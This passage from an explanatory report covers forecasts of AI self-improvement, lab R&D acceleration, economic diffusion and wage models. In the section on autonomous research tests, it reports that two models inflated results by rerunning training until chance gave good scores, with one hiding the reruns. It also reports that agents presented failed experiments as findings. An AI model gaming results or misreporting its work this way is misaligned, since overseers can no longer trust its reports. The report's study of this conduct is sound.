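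The size of the effect depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that doubling the supply of researchers, with no more computing power, multiplies research effort by 2^a, where a is between 0 and 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r times a is above 1. With a at 0.5, r would have to be above 2. Economists call this relationship Cobb–Douglas, and the AI Futures Project assumes something similar, according to a METR note on researcher productivity (2026). Under Cobb–Douglas, more researchers always help at least a little. If thinking and experiments are harder to substitute for each other than that, like drivers and lorries, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing. A fixed stock of chips then limits the pace of research, and no value of r would produce an explosion without more chips.

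People who expect an explosion reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Better researchers would also waste fewer experiments, by testing ideas on small models and stopping bad runs early. But some methods work on small models and fail on large ones. If companies have to test on nearly full-size models, and those models keep growing, experiments won't need less computing power.

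Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. Their baseline model implied that they can do so fairly easily. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, implied that they can't. The results disagree about whether computing power would be a bottleneck, and the data come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

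The companies treat computing power as scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, calls it a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. OpenAI also reports that in August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips going to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so researchers evidently had plenty of experiments waiting.

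Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave both sides some support in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so better software can evidently achieve a lot. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Finding good algorithms may take far more computing power than the final training run that uses them.

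Anthropic and Redwood Research also disagree about how much a given gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic observed a roughly fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replies that speeding up labour 40-fold would do much more than double progress. In the formula above, Anthropic's figure implies that a is about 0.19, so r would have to exceed 5 for the loop to accelerate.

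### How well anyone has measured the loop

To measure r, a researcher needs the growth of software efficiency and the growth of cumulative research effort over the same period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 2.6 doublings. If cumulative effort doubled once in that year, r would be 2.6. If it quadrupled, r would be 1.3, and if it grew eightfold, r would be below 0.9. These rates of effort are only illustrative, but they show that r can be above or below 1 depending on whether "effort" means staff alone or staff plus the computing power they use.

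*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that r combines. Capability progress lets AI take over more kinds of research task, while efficiency progress gets more output per chip from the tasks it already does. In Tadepalli's model, a software explosion needs both to be fast enough, and faster progress of one kind can't make up for slow progress of the other. Recent data suggest that capability progress is probably fast enough and that efficiency progress is close to the threshold. Tadepalli ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, and 49% of the runs produced an explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. According to the online reference page *Self-Improvement and Recursive Enhancement*, Forethought also gives about a 50%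 chance that software feedback speeds up progress, if human bottlenecks don't get in the way. The agreement isn't very reassuring, since anyone would get an estimate near 50% from an input that might fall on either side of a threshold.

Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a more general measure. They break the loop into links and ask how much a 1% gain at one link adds at the next. Multiplying these figures gives the strength of the whole loop. For example, if AI that is 10% better produces 5% more research, and 10% more research produces AI that is 8% better, the strength is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If the strength is above 1, the loop sustains itself. In the simplest model, where better AI produces proportionally more research, the strength is r. Wu and colleagues roughly estimate that today's loops are below the threshold but getting stronger. They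 also warn that AI could get better at AI research tests without getting better at the wider range of work that people pay for.

The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength at about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. Naam argues that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources because new ideas get harder to find. But Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

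A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. In a simple growth model, a loop of strength p eventually makes progress 1/(1 − p) times as fast as people and new chips would on their own. At Naam's figures, that is 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. At 0.5, progress becomes twice as fast and stays at that pace, so a company can double its rate of progress without being close to an explosion.

### How well AI does research by itself

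AI is best at research when software can score every attempt. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 models make 153 autonomous attempts to speed up the training of a small language model, some lasting eight days. Agents beat the human baseline. The company isn't convinced that the resulting methods would work on large models, but thinks the task is a useful test because it gives quick feedback.

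*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch chose a recent training technique called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked two models that had never seen it, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a technique that worked as well. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for that and excluded gains from lucky reruns, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

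Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its working that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol didn't mention the reruns in its write-up. This is an ethical problem, and also a practical one for the feedback loop, because a person then has to check everything.

Epoch couldn't repeat the test fairly on newer models because they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Even with that advantage, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 fell short of the original result, which suggests that having a good idea and carrying it out are both hard. The test covers only one technique, though, and Epoch says recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

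In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied research with no score to improve. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to separate agents running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the papers' authors to review what the agents wrote. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. Ordinary peer review would have been unreliable, because when a leading AI conference once had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

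The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, much like the authors' own, but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. In both cases, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget unused. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

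Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Still, these agents could do the engineering but couldn't reliably tell when an approach had failed and they should start again. It is less clear how much this limits AI's ability to speed up its own improvement, because much AI progress comes from improving results on known measures step by step, and agents are already good at that.

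### What is happening inside the companies

OpenAI says it met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, by September 2026. It wants a full automated researcher by March 2028. In mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. Only a tiny part of what the agents wrote was about planning what to work on.

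OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined what the agents do well and badly. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a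 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

Readers have good reasons to treat this estimate with caution. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Salvaggio notes that the report came out shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing and describes the report as commissioned by the company,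 although METR took no payment.

If the estimate is right, Naam's loop is too weak to explain it. A doubling of the pace fits a loop strength of about 0.5, which is still below the threshold of 1. The fit is only rough, because a benchmark index isn't the same as software efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. But one measurement of the pace isn't enough to distinguish a loop that will settle at twice the old speed from one whose strength is about to pass 1. METR would need later assessments to see whether the pace is still rising. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed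 its early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Which signs to watch

Companies most often quote the share of their code that AI writes. In May, Anthropic said AI wrote 80% of the code it merged. That share would make engineers five times as productive only if they did nothing except write code and every line was as valuable as before. Redwood Research (2025) guessed that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

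METR's note on researcher productivity shows how to properly calculate the effect of more code on research output. Besides writing code, a researcher has to think, run experiments and talk to colleagues. If code has a weight of 0.3 in a Cobb–Douglas formula (an illustrative figure), ten times as much code gives about twice as much research (10^0.3 ≈ 2). If extra code can't substitute for the other work at all, the gain is smaller still.

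Other popular measures mislead in similar ways. Agent-workdays measure how long agents run, not how much useful research they do, as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more computing power than a year earlier. Staff surveys are weak evidence too. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR criticised the company's survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Benchmarks are also becoming less useful at the top end, where capabilities are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

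Better evidence would be capabilities that improve at an increasing rate while staff and computing power grow at their usual rates. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest signal, and adds that the price of computing power should rise if algorithms improve much faster than the supply of chips grows. Further evidence would be agents starting to pass tests like those from Epoch and from Kirgis and colleagues, needing less help with their longest tasks, or taking over decisions about what to study.

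Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink any plan based on slow progress once AI has largely automated more than 50% of AI research. To apply this threshold, someone has to decide what the 50% is a share of. Epoch AI has started by listing more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. But if AI did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would only be twice as fast. At 90% it would be ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, so most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks on the list.

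## Estimating how fast firms and governments would put it to use

A better AI model changes nothing in a hospital or a tax office until people there use it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, governments and households, and the scenarios differ on it almost as much as they do on self-improvement. In *AI 2027*, new systems transform the economy soon after superintelligence arrives, while in CFG's "Plateau", firms take years to fit AI into their work.

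### Why it might take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but did so gradually. They expect the same of AI even if models keep improving rapidly, because a new ability has to pass through four stages before it changes society, and each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan set these out in slides for a World Bank conference, roughly as follows:

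| Stage | Example | What limits the speed | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A language model that can write code | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | A code editor built on the model | The model is capable but unreliable | Trials of people working with and without the product |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys |
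| Reorganisation | Software made to measure for each person or team | Organisations, laws and habits have to change | Economic statistics |

A model can do well on benchmarks and still make a poor product. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan describes an agent that is right 70% of the time. If it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a firm can give it only those tasks, but if it might fail at any task on any attempt, someone has to check everything it does. Narayanan's team measured models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

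Unreliable products spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from cases doctors had already spotted.

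Many people can also adopt a technology without using it much. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5–3.5% of working hours involved it. Those figures date from 2024 and are now too low, but it still matters whether adoption is measured by users or by hours of use.

Reorganisation is the slowest stage in this account because it often requires many parties to agree. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone.

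The stages also affect one another. As *Lab vs. Life* explains, the company in *AI 2027* develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers have to learn from how people use AI. If they are right, slow adoption would also slow invention, as it did with self-driving cars. This argument has held up badly in mathematics and programming, where software can check a model's answers and models have improved enormously without widespread adoption across the economy. It is more convincing for work in which success only becomes clear in practice.

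Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their main claim as models have improved. In the July 2026 talk, Narayanan said that reorganisation hadn't really started even in software engineering, one of the first professions to adopt AI. He made an exception for a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, but doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new organisation to study bottlenecks, the steps that stay slow and so limit everything else. They still think that human and organisational change sets the pace, but they criticise people who identify a bottleneck without asking whether anyone could remove it.

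A prediction of "decades" is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor told the *AI 2027* team that 2027 would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because, they say, the outcome depends on choices nobody has made yet. A planner who needs a date therefore has to work one out sector by sector.

### Why electric factories took forty years

The main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. When electricity became available, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. They gained little because the factory still worked the same way.

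The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which made the assembly line possible. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings. To do this, firms had to build new factories and change how they trained, hired and dismissed people. Narayanan estimates that the whole process took 40 years.

The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), adds a financial reason for the delay. Many steam-powered factories still worked well, so their owners had no reason to scrap them. In 1899, almost two decades after the first public power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. The surge in productivity came in the 1920s. Industries that were growing quickly electrified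 first, because they were building new factories anyway.

A firm that replaces a departing employee with an AI agent and changes nothing else repeats the mistake of the early factory owners. David's account also suggests how AI could spread faster than electricity did. New firms have no old equipment or procedures to protect, and an office costs much less to rebuild than a factory. If start-ups organised around AI take customers from older companies, an industry can change before most of its existing firms reorganise.

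### The case for a faster spread

A software company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, whereas electric motors had to come from a factory and be installed by electricians. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each technology.

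They are also unimpressed that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. In the guide, they object that popular charts compare it with social networks, which are of little use until your friends join, and with Spotify, which at first required an invitation. They also note that ChatGPT took another year to reach 200 million, implying that interest was fading. That second objection has held up poorly, since more than a billion people now use AI.

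Their stronger point is that having access to AI is different from using it well. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. But use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 and the software began choosing the model automatically. That supports the other side, because in this case a change to the product removed the obstacle without users having to learn anything.

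Averages also hide large differences between groups. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks most people have gained no tangible new goods from it. By contrast, more than 70% of software developers in a 2026 survey by the website Stack Overflow said they used AI every day.

The most important argument for speed is that AI could help to install itself. People had to redesign factories to use electric motors, but an AI agent might study how an office works, connect itself to the old databases and train the staff. In 2025 this still needed people, and OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. By most definitions, AGI could do those engineers' desk work. Narayanan replies that many of the limits lie outside the technology, in regulation or in professional knowledge that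 nobody has written down. AI could help to record that knowledge by interviewing experts or watching them work, but it couldn't change a law by itself or make a patient's tumour respond sooner to a drug.

### What studies have measured

Studies of AI at work measure its gains at different stages, from a single task to a finished product, and the gains tend to be smaller at later stages.

METR's 2025 trial looked at single tasks. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both margins of error included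 no effect. METR considered the new figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because some developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The slowdown is therefore out of date as a measure of how AI affects developers' speed, but the trial is still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

The most detailed study of effects on a whole company is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting). The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using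 AI, and accounted for other causes by using colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months as a comparison group.

The company reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The order made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its old level as they used it more. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI. AI therefore raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times the old level.

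The gains depended on the age of the code. In projects the company had started since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older projects the figure was 12%, too small to distinguish from no effect. This fits the history of electrification, in which new factories gained first. It also suggests that banks and government departments may gain less, since many of them run on very old software.

Reviewing became the bottleneck because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company gave much of the work to AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes as before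 without commenting. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is reassuring, though it wouldn't reveal code that is hard to maintain. Both sides of the argument can cite this result, because AI moved the bottleneck to human attention, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but then took over part of the reviewing within months.

He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, because it was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. Its monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the most productive people may simply have used it most. But the pressure on reviewers seems to be common. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written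 ones became common in their projects.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. The 180% is the top of a range, so the typical gap is smaller than these figures suggest. Still, anyone who had used coding activity to predict the supply of new software would have been far too optimistic.

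Science shows a similar pattern. Codreanu and colleagues, in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. Some of the backlog is good ideas that nobody would have had before, but its growth means that laboratory testing hasn't sped up as much as thinking of ideas. The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and METR's trial is a reason to treat it with caution.

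### When law and public trust set the pace

Self-driving cars show that a technology can face setbacks even after it works well enough to sell. By November 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo estimated from more than 270 million driverless miles that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. On November 11 California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, but it paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according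 to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as a case of people protecting the status quo at the expense of progress, since the cars are safer than human drivers. But California had a reason to act. An average over millions of ordinary miles is little guide to how a car will behave at a police roadblock. Waymo's cars also share their software, so a fault in one may be present in all of them. The state can take away one licence when a human driver ignores the police, but it may have to stop the whole fleet over a shared fault. Waymo can also send a repair to every car at once. Diffusion in a field like this may therefore come in jumps and reversals, which a smooth curve from past growth wouldn't predict.

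Law can speed up diffusion as well. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2000 American law that made electronic signatures valid, which let firms stop using paper for many contracts. Governments must also decide how to use AI themselves. In his slides, Narayanan describes a balance between hasty adoption and runaway bureaucracy. An agency that adopts AI slowly gives people worse service, but if it rushes, it may deny someone a benefit without being able to explain why.

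### How to estimate the pace in one sector

A useful estimate starts with one result in one sector, such as a new drug reaching patients. The forecaster lists every step between the AI's ability and that result, estimates how long each takes now, and finds the slowest. The forecaster then asks what takes up the time in that step and whether AI could shorten it. Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Clinical trials do limit how fast AI can cure diseases, but the forecaster still has to ask whether computer simulations or different rules could shorten the trials.

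The following durations are invented to show the method:

| Step | Years now | What takes the time | Years with strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a promising compound | 4 | Research and chemistry | 1 |
| Test it in cells and animals | 2 | Biological processes | 1 |
| Test it in people | 7 | Finding patients and waiting for results | 5 |
| Get approval | 1 | Checking the evidence | 0.5 |
| Bring it into general use | 3 | Guidelines, insurance and doctors' habits | 2 |
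| Total | 17 | | 9.5 |

If AI found the compound instantly and changed nothing else, the total would fall only from 17 years to 13. If AI helped at every step, it would fall to 9.5 years, with human trials taking up more than half of that time. AI can find suitable patients and analyse results quickly, but it can't shorten the wait for five-year survival data. A regulator could allow a quicker measure, such as a blood test that predicts survival, so the estimate depends partly on a legal decision.

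On these figures, a drug that an AI started looking for today would barely arrive within the five to ten years in which Amodei expects up to a century of medical progress. That would leave almost no time for research that builds on the results. AI might find ten times as many compounds, and companies could test them side by side, but the first would still take 9.5 years. The trials would also compete for patients and staff.

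The same method gives a much shorter timeline for software. Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it to users, and estimates that building was only about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, engineers would be at most 1.5 times as productive. Any larger gain has to come from deciding and delivering. Neither involves anything as slow as a clinical trial, and the company that He and colleagues studied handed over much of its code review to AI within months. A forecaster should therefore expect further gains over a few years, and sooner at new firms than at those with old code.

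For a government benefits office, the slowest step may be changing the law. Suppose an AI could assess claims today, but buying and testing the system would take two years, and the law requires an official to make each decision. Suppose also that parliament would need three years to change the law. Full automation would take five years if the office waited for the change before buying the system, or three if both went ahead at the same time. AI could shorten the purchase by drafting the contract and running the tests. Before full automation, the office could use AI to prepare cases for its officials, so the forecast should give one date for assistance and a later one for automation.

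## Working out the effects on growth, jobs and ownership

When a benefits office automates its decisions, it handles claims more cheaply and some of its officials need new jobs. Whether those officials end up richer or poorer depends on the rest of the economy, including how much work still needs people, how quickly other employers can expand and who owns the AI. Economists build models to trace these effects through every industry at once. The models show which assumptions lead to rising wages and which lead to a collapse in wages, but they can't predict which future will happen.

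### Why wages could keep rising or collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats all human work as a collection of tiny tasks. To teach a class, for example, a lecturer recalls theories, prepares slides, makes sense of questions and notices when students look confused. The model ranks tasks by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Either people or capital can do tasks below a certain threshold, but only people can do those above it, and the threshold rises every year. Capital means anything people can build and then use to produce things, such as machines, factories and the chips that run AI. Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can, which is stricter than most definitions.

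Automation pushes wages in two directions. Machines make some things cheaper, so the economy produces more and the remaining human work becomes more valuable. But displaced workers crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. New investment helps workers because it makes them scarcer relative to machines. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

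Workers earn more than machines as long as they are scarcer. If the economy has equal amounts of capital and labour, measured by how much work each can do, that advantage disappears once machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it disappears at about 91%. Past that point, some people have to compete with machines for tasks, and pay falls to what a machine would earn. In one example with ten times as much capital, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Soon afterwards they drop by about 85%, so rising wages are weak evidence that they will keep rising.

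The long-run outcome for wages depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. The brain has finite computing power, so there may be a hardest task. If there is, automation eventually reaches it, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. If there is always a harder task, wages can rise forever, provided automation doesn't outpace investment. Under the paper's illustrative settings, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year. Wages grow fastest, at 18% a year, when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. When machines take over 15%, wage growth falls to 6%, and above 18% wages collapse.

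Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Grow at roughly 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink quickly at first, then slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

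In both AGI cases the economy ends up growing by 18% a year, while wages settle at a little over a third of their starting level.

Many economists would object that new technology has always created new jobs. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs combine old basic tasks in new ways. For example, a "prompt engineer" decides what output is wanted, types an instruction, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. People did all these things before generative AI existed, and a machine that can do each of them can do the new job too. This reply is convincing only if AI can do every basic task. People may also want a human priest or judge even when a machine would do as well, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages rising.

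Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even if human tasks never run out. If AI speeds up research, wages can recover after a collapse because better technology also makes human work more productive. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to occur but don't combine them, so the model doesn't determine whether wages rise or fall in the long run.

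### How one slow half limits the whole economy

Suppose an economy produces houses from design and building work, and spends the same amount on each. If AI makes design free, houses get cheaper, but people still have to do the building work. How much the economy gains depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 0.5, making design 10% cheaper relative to building work raises the amount of design used per unit of building work by only about 5%.

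At that elasticity, total output is the harmonic mean of the two halves. If AI makes one half x times as productive and the other stays the same, output is 2x/(1 + x) times as large. For x = 10 that is 1.82, and for x = 100 it is 1.98. Even an infinitely productive half only doubles output. The result is very different if the halves are easier to substitute:

| Elasticity of substitution | One half 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely productive |
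|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times the output | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Automating the second half as well removes the limit. If both halves become 100 times as productive, so does the economy. Automating only part of the second half also raises output considerably. Suppose the elasticity is still 0.5 and AI makes the first half and half of the second infinitely productive, leaving people a quarter of all tasks. Output can then reach four times its original level, or sixteen times if all the displaced workers move into the remaining quarter of tasks.

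The slow half also receives most of the money. When one half is 100 times as productive as the other and the elasticity is 0.5, 99% of spending goes to the less productive half. A bottleneck that holds back growth can therefore benefit the people who work in it. Forecasters who argue that bottlenecks will stop AI from transforming the economy, but also predict that workers will get almost nothing, need to explain why people won't be the bottleneck.

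A shortage of machines can also limit growth. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, automating every task only doubles output because the stock of capital stays equal to the supply of labour. With ten times as much capital, output rises elevenfold.

### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Anton Korinek now heads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which applies a task model to the United States up to 2030. Anthropic sells the technology, which is a reason to look closely at the assumptions, all of which the paper lists. The three scenarios have no probabilities attached, so it would be wrong to say that Anthropic predicts 12% unemployment.

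The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, account for 62.4% of workers. AI directly affects only the tasks in these occupations, and it affects everyone else, such as builders, cleaners and drivers, indirectly. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is set at 0.5, though published estimates range from below 1 to above it. Workers start with 60% of national income (the labour share), and owners of capital get the rest.

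All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI could help with 14% of the economy's tasks, based on how people use Claude at work, and people used it about 10% of the time on those tasks, based partly on a Census Bureau survey of firms. That comes to just 1.4% of all work. The scenarios then differ in how fast AI improves and spreads and in how much it disrupts jobs:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
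|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it on them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
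| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Some of the assumptions are based on data. Automation appears to make up about half of the use of Claude's chat service and about three quarters of the use by software connected directly to the model. In the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, then fell to about half the number of automated ones. The most extreme values aren't based on data, because nothing like them has happened.

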